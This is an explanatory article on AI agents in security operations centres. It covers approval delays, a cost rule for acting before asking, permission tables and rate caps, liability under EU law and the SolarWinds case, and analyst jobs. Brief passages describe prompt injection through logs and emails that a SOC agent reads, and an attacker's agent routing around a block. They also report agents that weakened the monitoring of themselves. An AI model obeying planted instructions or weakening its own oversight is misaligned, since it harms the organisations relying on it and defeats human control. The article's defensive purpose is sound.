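In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, a fairly short delay would have made an approval useless. CrowdStrike traced the attack, and Columbus gives the times. A firewall or access control blocked the attacker's AI agent inside the network. After 29 seconds, the agent tried database commands against the domain controller instead, the server that manages the network's accounts and logins. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes, scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack or sometimes use directly.

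The table compares those times with a hypothetical approval request. In this example, the blocked attempt raised an alert, the SOC's own agent investigated for three minutes, and an analyst took 15 minutes to answer.

| Minutes and seconds | The attack | The approval request |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A control blocks the attacker's agent | The SOC receives an alert |
| 0:29 | The attacker's agent turns to the domain controller | The SOC's agent is gathering evidence |
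| 3:00 | The attack continues | The SOC's agent asks to isolate the first machine |
| 17:29 | The attacker has five password hashes | The request is still waiting |
| 18:00 | The attacker can start using them | The analyst approves |

The approval arrives 31 seconds after the theft. By then isolating the first machine is the wrong action, because it does not recover the stolen password hashes. The SOC has to reset the passwords and find out where the attacker has used the hashes. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, which would be 375 during the analyst's 15 minutes. A request for approval should therefore expire after a few minutes, and the agent should replace it when the evidence changes.

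An answer from the analyst within five minutes would have come in time. The agent could also have acted in time by isolating the machine at minute three and then asking the analyst whether to release it. The analyst would still have had 15 minutes to think, and if the alert had been false, someone would have lost the use of one machine for that time.

Other decisions still need a person even when the attack is this fast. After the theft, someone who knows the hospital has to decide whether to reset every password while staff are treating patients.

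### When to act before asking

Whether an agent should wait for approval depends on how much harm the delay could do and how much harm a mistake could do. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *h* the harm per minute while it continues, *d* the approval delay in minutes, and *C* the harm done by containing something harmless.

If the agent asks first, a real attack does *h* × *d* of harm during the wait, so the expected cost of asking is *p* × *h* × *d*. If the agent acts immediately, the organisation pays *C* whenever the alert turns out to be false, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The agent should act before asking when

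*p* × *h* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If the chance of an attack is 60 per cent, the harm is 2,000 dollars a minute and the delay is 15 minutes, the left side is 0.6 × 2,000 × 15 = 18,000 dollars. For a laptop that costs 5,000 dollars to isolate wrongly, the right side is 0.4 × 5,000 = 2,000 dollars, so the agent should act. Wrongly isolating a production server, which runs a service that customers or staff are using, might cost 500,000 dollars. The right side is then 0.4 × 500,000 = 200,000 dollars, so the agent should ask.

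The same rule gives the lowest chance of an attack at which acting immediately makes sense:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *h* × *d*).

| Approval delay | Laptop | Production server |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 56% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 14% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 1% | 51% |

With a 15-minute delay, the laptop decision hardly depends on how well the agent estimates *p*, because anything above 14 per cent justifies isolation. The server decision depends on the agent reliably distinguishing 90 per cent from 95 per cent, and agents' confidence scores are far too inaccurate for that. Staffing matters as much as the agent, because if nobody will answer for four hours at night, the rule favours disconnecting even the production server at a 60 per cent chance of attack.

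The rule also assumes that the analyst always answers correctly. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts accepted 54 per cent of the agent's wrong malicious verdicts. If they approved wrongful containment as often, asking about the server would cost 18,000 + 0.54 × 200,000 = 126,000 dollars, not counting the cost of real attacks that they wrongly dismissed. Asking would still be cheaper than acting, but by much less than the rule implies.

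Harm also builds up unevenly, and may jump when the attacker reaches an important server. In the Argentine attack, a 10-minute delay might have caused very little harm and a 20-minute delay a great deal. A SOC should therefore treat *h* × *d* as its estimate of the extra loss during the wait.

### Decisions made in advance

Nobody will estimate these costs during an attack, so a SOC has to do it beforehand for each class of machine and account. The result might look like this:

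| Class | What the agent may do at once | What needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | Isolate it for an hour | Erase it |
| Ordinary account | End its sessions and block logins for an hour | Disable it permanently |
| Production server | Block its connection to one suspicious address | Disconnect it |
| Domain controller or medical equipment | Save the evidence and call the analyst on duty | Any change |

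The agent takes the smallest reversible step first. Suppose wrongly blocking one address on the production server costs 20,000 dollars. The right side of the rule falls to 8,000 dollars, below the 18,000 on the left, so the agent can block the address immediately and ask an analyst whether to disconnect the server. This gives the analyst more time only if the attacker has no other route.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that defenders should hand over even this much. He argues that an attacker loses little when an attempt fails, while a defender's mistake can take down the system it was supposed to protect. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his conclusion that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that defence by agents cannot yet be relied on. By contrast, Microsoft, which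 sells AI-based defences, responds to the speed of attacks by urging organisations to invest in them, according to Coker (2026) in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*.

Chismon's argument is convincing for production servers but much less so for laptops. The NCSC itself suggests judging automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, and isolating one laptop for an hour looks acceptable on nearly all of these. A fast response also doesn't have to rely on a language model's judgement, since fixed rules like those in the NCSA's router can act just as quickly.

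An agent's permissions need to be written down so that staff don't have to work them out from software settings. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table with one row for each kind of work. Each row sets how freely the agent may act, separately for actions such as reading, sending and deleting. It also lists the person who answers for the agent, the point at which someone can approve or reverse an action, and the harm that remains possible. Each row has an expiry date, so that a permission that made sense for one model does not carry over unnoticed to the next.

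Containment can have an expiry time, so that a mistaken action nobody remembers to reverse doesn't lock someone out for days. But an attacker can wait for it to expire, so the SOC has to decide what happens if nobody has reviewed the case by then. A suspicious laptop should probably stay isolated until morning, while a shared server may have to come back online under close monitoring.

All of this still depends on having someone on duty at all hours. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time people before allowing for holidays and illness. The analyst on duty also needs the authority to disconnect a production server, because having to wake a manager first adds a second approval delay to the analyst's own.

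A SOC can measure these delays in rehearsals before an attack happens. It can time each stage separately, from the alert to the request, the answer and the completed containment, as DIVD did after its attack. At least one rehearsal should take place at night, and one should begin with a wrongful containment so that staff practise undoing it.

### One mistake repeated many times

The act-or-ask rule applies to one case at a time. If an agent wrongly isolates 5,000 laptops for the same reason, each isolation can satisfy the rule even though the total cost is 25 million dollars.

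The best-known example of an error spreading this way involved no AI agent. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to security software on its customers' Windows machines. The update made the software look for a 21st input when it had received only 20, and the machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

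Withdrawing the update did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many of them crashed again each time they started, before they could receive a correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. An action is reversible only if the machine can still receive the command that reverses it. An isolated laptop therefore needs to stay connected to the security software's control server.

CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages. A first stage of 1 per cent would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million, if someone had noticed the problem before the next stage. A cap on actions per hour similarly limits the damage an agent can do. If it can isolate at most 20 laptops an hour, wrongful isolations cost at most 100,000 dollars an hour.

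A real outbreak could also need more than 20 isolations in an hour. When the agent reaches the cap, the system should alert an analyst who can raise it, because the remaining machines would otherwise stay exposed. Separate caps for laptops, accounts and servers make it harder for an attacker to use up the whole allowance with false alarms on unimportant machines.

An attacker might also trick the agent into harming the organisation, for example by making a payment server look compromised so that the agent disconnects it. The organisation can prevent this by listing systems that the agent may never disconnect. But the list will include systems that attackers most want to control, such as domain controllers, so alerts about these need the fastest human response.

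A stop switch should shut down the language model, block the agent's accounts, and cancel any commands still waiting to run, since these could run even after the model has stopped. It should leave existing containments in place until an analyst has checked them, because lifting them could release a real attacker. Columbus suggests that security teams measure how long it takes to shut down their own agents, which they can do only by trying it.

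### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security software, combines several of these controls. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software first joins signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident. When the signals indicate with high confidence that an attack such as ransomware is under way, the software identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls and acts without waiting for approval.

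Defender can disable an account, or have other machines that run Defender block connections to a compromised machine. Because the other machines enforce the block, this works even if the compromised machine does not run Defender. On critical servers, Defender can limit the block to certain kinds and directions of traffic so that the server keeps working. Analysts can see and undo each action, and administrators can exempt particular accounts.

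Analysts are therefore on the loop for containment and keep control of the slower work that follows, such as finding out how the attacker got in. The partial block on critical servers is especially useful because it limits the harm from a mistake in cases where the act-or-ask rule would otherwise require a long wait. Exemptions are riskier. An organisation may want to exempt its administrators' accounts to avoid locking them out, but an attacker who steals one of those accounts gets the exemption too. Buyers should also ask how often the feature wrongly contains something harmless, because they cannot work this out from a description of the design.

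### The agent's own access

An agent that can disable accounts and disconnect machines is a valuable target. Microsoft warns, in the report that Coker describes, that an attacker who takes over an agent inherits its access to other services. The attacker may not need a password, because a SOC's agent constantly reads logs and emails in which attackers can place malicious instructions. In 2025, CrowdStrike found attackers injecting such instructions into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations.

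A SOC should therefore treat its agent as a privileged account, like an administrator's. ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* recommends giving autonomous agents the same scrutiny as any other user, granting them only the access they need and separately limiting the tools they can use. Access that lasts only as long as a task is safer than permanent access. Microsoft's testers, who attack systems with permission, attribute most of their successes to "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", a problem that long predates AI.

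A SOC can apply this by separating investigation from action. The agent that reads alerts and logs gets read-only access, like the university SOC's agent, and can only submit requests in a fixed format. Ordinary software checks each request against the asset class, the hourly cap and the list of protected systems before carrying it out. Text planted in a log could still trick the agent into asking to isolate a harmless laptop, but the software would block a request to isolate 5,000 laptops or a domain controller.

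The agent should have no access to the settings that define these limits or to the systems that monitor it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission and weakened the company's monitoring of them. The software that carries out the actions should keep its own log, which the agent cannot change, of each request, the evidence behind it, the rule or person that allowed it, and the result. If the only record is the agent's summary, investigators may be unable to tell whether the agent broke a rule or followed a bad one.

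## Who answers for a decision an agent made?

When an agent closes an alert about a real attack, several people have usually shaped the outcome, and the person named on the ticket may have had the least influence. A chief information security officer (CISO) interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* asked who is responsible when a language model makes a mistake: "The analyst? The SOC manager? The CISO? The vendor?" The officer expected a customer hit by ransomware to care little about the technology and want someone to answer for the damage.

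### One missed attack

In an invented case, a machinery manufacturer pays an outside firm to run its SOC, and the firm uses a vendor's agent. At 05:10, the agent checks an alert about an unusual login to a file server. Its search for related activity finds nothing, because the manufacturer stopped collecting that server's full logs in the spring to save money. The agent proposes to close the alert, with a stated confidence of 0.93.

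The firm's rules require a person to approve any closure that involves a server. The analyst on shift has 40 such approvals to finish in the last hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each, and approves this one. Nine days later, attackers encrypt the server and several others.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst on shift | The agent's summary, a screenshot of an empty search, and the length of the queue | This one decision, by taking time from the other 39 |
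| SOC manager at the outside firm | How many approvals each analyst handled, and that analysts rejected almost none | Which closures need approval, and whether analysts see the verdict first |
| Leaders of the outside firm | Which logs arrived from the customer, and how the agent used them | Night staffing, and checks for missing logs |
| Manufacturer's security chief | That the company had cut the server's logs | The logging budget, and the risk the company accepted |
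| Vendor | From its own tests, that the agent often closed real attacks after empty searches | The agent's instructions, and the warnings given to customers |

A more careful analyst might not have caught the attack either. Repeating the search would have given the same empty result. The analyst would have needed to know that a busy file server always leaves records, and to have time to ask why this one had left none. Even when the evidence is visible, analysts often accept a wrong benign verdict, as 46 per cent did in Bono's phishing trial. If about half of a SOC's competent analysts would have made the same decision in the same conditions, replacing the one who made it will not prevent the next missed attack.

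The vendor knew that the agent read too much into empty searches, and the security chief knew that the logs were missing, but neither knew both. The outside firm was best placed to connect these facts because it ran the agent on the customer's logs every day. It arguably bears the largest share of responsibility in this case, although the ticket does not name it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it.

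One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a headline.

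Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse. But they based their wrong decision on incorrect information, much like an analyst whose search returns no results and who does not know that the logs are missing.

In another example, from 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They misjudged the situation, and the plane crashed 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Under its certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the pilots could have failed. A vendor can defend its agent the same way, by pointing out that a person approved the closure, whether or not 90 seconds was enough time.

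People sometimes blame the manufacturer rather than the operator, as they did after the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the software before the press took up the story. Elish therefore expects operators to become crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before anyone has investigated.

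A SOC meets some of these conditions. Ransomware becomes public quickly, and a ticket names an analyst who had a chance to stop it. But customers and journalists rarely know who was on shift, and a breach investigation can take months. An analyst probably risks more blame from an employer than from the public. Elish's few chosen cases show how this kind of blame arises, but not how often. They also concern public perceptions more than legal liability, which can fall on different people.

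### Is a human check a real safeguard?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do. The promise of oversight then makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors blame the staff who were supposed to watch the algorithms.

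Green proposes that the institution carry the burden instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify the use and produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification.

SOCs differ from the government offices in the study. An analyst can often check an agent's claim against a log, whereas an official predicting whether a defendant will reoffend has nothing comparable to look up. Analysts at the university SOC also overruled the agent's malicious verdicts fairly often. But they accepted every benign verdict, and Green's criticism applies fully to those. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Green's observation that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, as does the analyst in the invented case.

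A serious reply to Green and Elish is that someone who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to take care over it, and a standard to point to when refusing an unsafe instruction. Dave Chismon of the NCSC takes a similar position on defensive actions. Practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* warned that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. If no particular person is responsible for a decision, everyone can assume that someone else checked it.

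Aviation has held the pilot responsible for decades. Under a US rule that Elish quotes, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. Flying became much safer over the same period, but Elish credits highly automated systems with much of the improvement, and the rule may have had little to do with it.

The rule gives a pilot authority as well as responsibility, so a pilot can refuse to take off in a faulty plane. The analyst in the invented case could not refuse the queue, restore the logs or change the agent. Naming the analyst would have made them responsible without giving them any of that authority, and it is hard to see how that could have improved the decision.

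A SOC can keep the benefit of naming who is responsible if it names the person who controls each part of the decision. The manager answers for the approval rule and the time it leaves for each case, and the security chief answers for the missing logs. The analyst answers for a decision when the evidence was available and there was time to read it. Before the SOC counts approval as a safeguard, the manager should plant some wrong closures in the queue and measure how many the analysts reject. This test would meet Green's demand for evidence on a scale that is practical for a SOC.

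### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider of such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

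Article 26 probably does not apply to most SOC agents. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but its recital 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Where the article does apply, an analyst with 90 seconds per case and no power over the queue would be poor evidence of compliance.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page applies this to an electricity grid. A system that watches the grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff is not high-risk, and the Commission notes that it works independently of the equipment that controls the grid. A system that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data, to support decisions such as shutting down parts of the grid, is high-risk. An agent that did both jobs would no longer serve cybersecurity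 alone, and one that could disconnect control equipment would do much more than the Commission's first system, which monitors networks and alerts staff.

Security tools can also fall under the Act in other ways. Open Legal Blog Archive's *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) notes that, according to the Commission's guidance, the rules for regulated products could cover cybersecurity AI if its failure could create or increase a hazard. A security function built into an industrial machine might meet that test, but a SOC agent in an office network is unlikely to.

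Monitoring of employees is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a tutoring platform that suspends a tutor's account for a month when a performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks. The platform is high-risk because it evaluates workers and can end their work. A tool that tracks parcels and reports unexpected routes is not high-risk, because any monitoring of couriers is incidental. An agent that locks an account because a thief seems to have the password looks more like the parcel tool. An agent that scores employees on how likely they are to leak data and sends the scores to their managers looks much more like the tutoring platform.

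These examples rest on draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect the guidelines to influence regulators, although they are not strictly binding. Since the draft appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A vendor's own description of its product will therefore matter a great deal.

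The regulation postponing the EU AI Act's high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not bind any SOC in December 2026, but they are a reasonable checklist for a SOC that wants to know whether its oversight is real.

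A lighter duty applies to any organisation that uses AI, whatever the system's risk class. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July, they have only had to take measures to support staff in learning about it.

### Management duties and reporting deadlines

Executives have more immediate duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, including much of machinery manufacturing. Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National law must make it possible to hold the management body liable if the company breaks the rules on those measures. The measures include incident handling and the security of suppliers, so management's approval should cover a decision to let an outside firm's agent close alerts. The manufacturer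 in the invented case cannot hand this duty to the outside firm. The firm has its own NIS2 duties because the directive also covers companies that manage security for others.

Article 23 sets deadlines for reporting a significant incident, such as one that causes severe disruption or financial loss. In the United States, a 2023 rule from the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires listed companies to disclose material incidents, meaning those that matter to investors. Suppose the manufacturer has a listed US parent. Staff find the encrypted servers at 09:00 on a Thursday, and the parent decides the following Monday that the incident is material.

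| Duty | When it falls due | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | Friday, 09:00 |
| NIS2 incident notification | 72 hours after the company becomes aware | Sunday, 09:00 |
| SEC disclosure | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | Friday of the following week |
| NIS2 final report | One month after the incident notification | About a month later |

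The company cannot gain time by putting off its judgement on materiality, because the SEC's rule requires that judgement without unreasonable delay.

An agent can make it unclear when the NIS2 reporting deadlines start to run. In the invented case, nobody knew about the attack until Thursday, so the deadlines should run from then. But suppose an agent had correctly identified the encryption at 02:00 and its report had gone unread for seven hours. The directive does not specify whether a company counts as aware of something only its software has found. A cautious SOC would count from 02:00 and make sure such a report reaches someone immediately.

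### Decisions about staff accounts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract. In that case the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. The European Commission proposed changes to the article in November 2025, so a SOC should check the wording in force.

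Locking an employee's account for an hour after a suspicious login probably does not count as a significant effect. Blocking a freelancer from all paid work for a month could well count, and so could an automatic finding of data theft that leads to dismissal. Starting with short, reversible containment, as advised earlier, therefore also reduces the legal risk.

Green sees a loophole in the word "solely", because an organisation can add a person who approves whatever the software proposes. European data-protection authorities have tried to close that loophole by requiring that this person have real authority to change the decision. A SOC that approves every proposed suspension within seconds would struggle to meet that requirement.

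EU practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* disagreed about the law. One analyst believed no regulations existed, while a security engineer thought regulations made it impossible to automate work with language models. Both were wrong, at least for ordinary alert work. The legal limits depend on what the agent does and whom it affects, so a SOC has to check them for each kind of action.

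### How the SolarWinds case ended

The best-known attempt to hold a security chief personally liable ended without a ruling on most of the issues that worried the profession. In 2020, the public learned that attackers had put malicious code into updates from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks. The SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

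The case was about what SolarWinds had told investors, and did not claim that Brown was liable for failing to spot an intruder. In July 2024, a judge threw out most of the case but let some fraud claims about the company's security disclosures go ahead, including against Brown, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). On 20 November 2025, the SEC and both defendants agreed to dismiss the case with prejudice, so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again.

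The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the regulator dismissed the case at its discretion and that this does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The dismissal therefore offers security chiefs limited reassurance. In future, the SEC could still sue an executive who tells investors that analysts review every alert when an agent closes most of them without an analyst seeing them.

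The lawsuit was also brought against the executive rather than an analyst, which qualifies the crumple-zone argument. Regulators look for the people who signed public statements or approved the measures. An analyst is more likely to be disciplined at work than taken to court.

American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports another worry, that regulators would use honest internal risk assessments against the people who wrote them, which would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. The same fear could affect what a SOC records about its agents' actions. Without those records, the only evidence may be a closed ticket with an analyst's name on it.

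### A record that makes responsibility traceable

For each decision, a SOC needs to preserve the information the agent and the analyst had at the time. For the missed attack, the record might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Entry for the invented case |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Each search with its exact wording, time range and result, and a note that the server's full logs were unavailable |
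| Version | The model, the agent software and the full text of the instructions in use that morning |
| Stated uncertainty | The original draft: "No related activity found", confidence 0.93 |
| Approval | The analyst's name, the rule that required approval, and the manager who set that rule |
| Time available | Opened at 05:31:10 and approved at 05:32:40, with 40 approvals due within the hour |

With these entries, an investigator could trace the error to the missing logs in minutes. The note about the logs is the most valuable entry and the hardest to produce, because the agent cannot report a gap it has not detected. Ordinary software can add the note by checking whether each server is still sending its usual records.

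The record has to keep the agent's draft separate from the report the analyst signs, because analysts may delete statements of uncertainty from the draft, as they did on 26 tickets at the university SOC. The searches the agent ran matter more than its account of its reasoning, since a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its verdict. Recording the model's version number is not enough, because the vendor may have withdrawn that model before anyone investigates.

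The time entry could easily be misused. A 90-second approval makes the analyst look careless unless the reader also sees the length of the queue, which shows that the manager's rule left no more time. A SOC should also decide beforehand who may read these records and for what purpose, or analysts will reasonably suspect that managers keep the records to build cases against staff.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is a sensible starting point even for agents outside its high-risk rules, but some intruders stay hidden for longer. Keeping the records of closed alerts for a year or more would cost little compared with a breach that nobody can explain.

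### Contracts with outside providers

When an outside firm runs the SOC, the customer can see only the records its contract entitles it to see. Arctic Wolf, which monitors security for other companies, plans to show customers and partners what each agent did, why it made its decision, and where a person had to step in. *75 Percent Of SOC Roles Could Become ‘Almost Entirely Agentic’* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Arctic Wolf's chief executive, Nick Schneider, expected in October 2026 to release this view within months. He also plans to let customers "denote where they want a human involved". That human could work for Arctic Wolf or for the partner firm that sold the service.

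The plan lets the customer, who knows best which servers matter, choose which decisions a human must make. It is still a vendor's promise, and Schneider acknowledged that a lot of product work remained. Reserving a decision for a human is also not enough by itself. In the invented case, the outside firm's rules already required a person to approve every closure that involved a server, and the analyst still wrongly approved one.

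Since the person may work for either of two companies, the contract has to specify which company must answer, how quickly, and what the agent does if nobody replies. It should also limit how many such decisions one analyst handles in an hour. Otherwise, a provider could send them all to one overworked analyst and still honour the customer's choice.

A customer also needs to know when the provider changes the model or its instructions, because tests of the old version may no longer apply. The customer should have the right to plant its own test attacks and to receive the full record of any alert it asks about. The provider needs to know when the customer stops collecting a log. A contract clause requiring that notice would probably have done more to prevent the missed attack than another layer of approval.

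Compensation will rarely match the damage. If the manufacturer pays 200,000 dollars a year and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees, the cap covers about 2 per cent of a breach that costs 10.22 million dollars, the figure that Casoria and colleagues use. The manufacturer bears the rest unless it has insurance. It has good reason to insist on test results before it signs, because the provider has much less to lose from a missed attack.

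## What happens to analysts' jobs and training?

As agents take over routine triage, analysts spend more time managing the agents and handling cases the agents cannot settle. *Rethinking AI Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), from the non-profit certification body ISC2, reports a May survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Over the previous year, 63 per cent had spent more time reviewing AI output, and 65 per cent had spent more time deciding when to trust it. Hands-on work showed no clear overall decline, with 35 per cent spending less time on it and 32 per cent spending more.

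These figures describe tasks, so they do not show how many analysts employers will need, or how new analysts will learn if an agent handles the cases they used to practise on.

### The new tasks

The tunnel alerts at the university SOC, which analysts often closed because students use such tunnels, can illustrate each part of the new work.

An analyst who reviews the agent's cases must decide whether the evidence supports each verdict. In a case about a tunnel, that means finding out whose machine opened it and what else that machine did. The reviewer needs the same skills as an analyst who investigates by hand, such as reading logs and recognising attackers' methods, and must also notice searches the agent should have run but did not.

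If the agent keeps marking students' tunnels as uncertain, someone has to improve its instructions, perhaps by telling it to expect tunnels from student housing when the device has raised no other alert. The analyst then has to test the agent on old cases, including real attacks, because a loosely worded instruction could also lead the agent to dismiss an attacker who has taken over a student's laptop. This work requires clear writing and careful testing. Vakulov (2026), in *The SOC Is Changing Fast*, advises analysts to write down why they ignored, escalated or delayed an alert, so that people or machines can reuse the reasoning.

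Sometimes it is better to narrow the detection rule so that the alert never fires, for example by leaving out student housing but still covering servers and staff computers. Whoever changes the rule needs to know the SIEM's query language and work out which attacks the narrower rule will miss. Employers in Crowley's survey wanted SIEM proficiency in new staff more often than any other technology skill.

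Threat hunters look for attacks that raised no alert. They might search for tunnels from machines that have never used one, or for similar services that the rule does not cover. They need to know attack techniques well and be able to turn a suspicion into a search. Spare time alone will not produce good hunting. In Crowley's survey, 16 per cent of respondents did not prioritise their hunts, and another 20 per cent left the priorities to individual analysts.

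Suppose a threat hunter finds a network tunnel on the payroll server two days before payday. Someone has to decide whether to disconnect the server and explain the choice to the finance director, including what the team does not yet know. That person needs to understand the business, speak plainly and have the authority to act.

Employers have only begun to hire for this mix of skills. Crowley expects a generalist analyst with strong AI skills to emerge, but found no sign of the role in hiring data by June 2026. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* that SOC orchestration had become one of the three main areas of AI security hiring. Another was red-teaming, or attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses.

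### How changed tasks affect the number of jobs

If agents save 45 per cent of analysts' hours, as in the earlier worked example, a firm that monitors 100 customers with 50 analysts could do the same work with about 28. Whether it cuts the other 22 posts depends on its customers, budget and competitors.

Job cuts are most likely if analysts already checked every alert and customers want lower bills. But a small SOC may have no jobs to cut, because a team of five that keeps one seat filled around the clock needs nearly all of its people however few cases arrive. It can cut jobs only by leaving the agent unsupervised at night or paying an outside firm to take over.

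If many alerts used to go unchecked, the firm can keep all 50 analysts and have them cover about 82 per cent more work. Hiring freezes also encourage employers to expand coverage this way. Security leaders in Crowley's survey named staffing limits as their main constraint, and Crowley notes that technology budgets move faster than approvals for new posts, so a SOC may be able to buy an agent when it cannot hire an analyst.

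Lower prices could also bring in organisations that had no monitoring before. To keep all 50 analysts busy, the firm would need about 182 customers, an increase of 82 per cent. If analysts' pay makes up half its price and it passes on the whole saving, the price falls by about 22 per cent, ignoring the cost of the agents. That discount seems unlikely to attract enough customers unless many organisations were only just unable to afford the service. New customers that close their own SOCs to join would add posts at the firm but remove them elsewhere.

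Managers could cut posts too early if they overestimate what the agents do. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 SOC staff by Swimlane, which sells security automation. Three quarters of leaders said AI was extensively deployed across several security functions, compared with about half of practitioners. The leaders and practitioners worked for different organisations, so the gap does not prove that leaders misjudge their own teams.

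### Employment in 2025 and 2026

Security teams were losing jobs before agents became common. In a survey of 16,029 professionals, ISC2 (2025) found that 24 per cent reported layoffs and 36 per cent reported budget cuts, both down one percentage point from 2024. ISC2 linked these figures to economic conditions. In another ISC2 survey that year, 44 per cent of respondents said AI had not yet affected their organisation's hiring, according to Digitalisation World's *The rise of AI in cybersecurity*.

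By May 2026, 56 per cent of the AI users that ISC2 surveyed thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level posts, and 12 per cent thought it had increased the need. Over half also believed AI was creating new kinds of entry-level work. AI could be doing both, but ISC2 collected opinions about what employers need and did not count posts.

Surveys that asked about actual cuts disagree widely. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*, reports that 56 per cent of respondents to a survey by Barracuda, a security vendor, had seen cuts linked to AI. In a survey by SANS and its certification arm, GIAC, only 16 per cent cited reduced headcount, according to BriefGlance's *Cybersecurity's Real Crisis*. Barracuda asked whether AI had affected security headcount "at all", so losing a single post could count.

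The two surveys also differ on which jobs were affected. Barracuda found the cuts evenly divided between entry-level and higher roles, while SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) reports that SANS's leaders said AI mostly reduces entry-level jobs. BriefGlance gives a "32% reduction" for SOC and security analysts. This probably means that 32 per cent of respondents named those roles as affected, because so few organisations reported cuts that a loss of a third of all analysts would be hard to explain. SANS sells training, so it benefits from its headline finding that 60 per cent of organisations say their teams lack the right skills.

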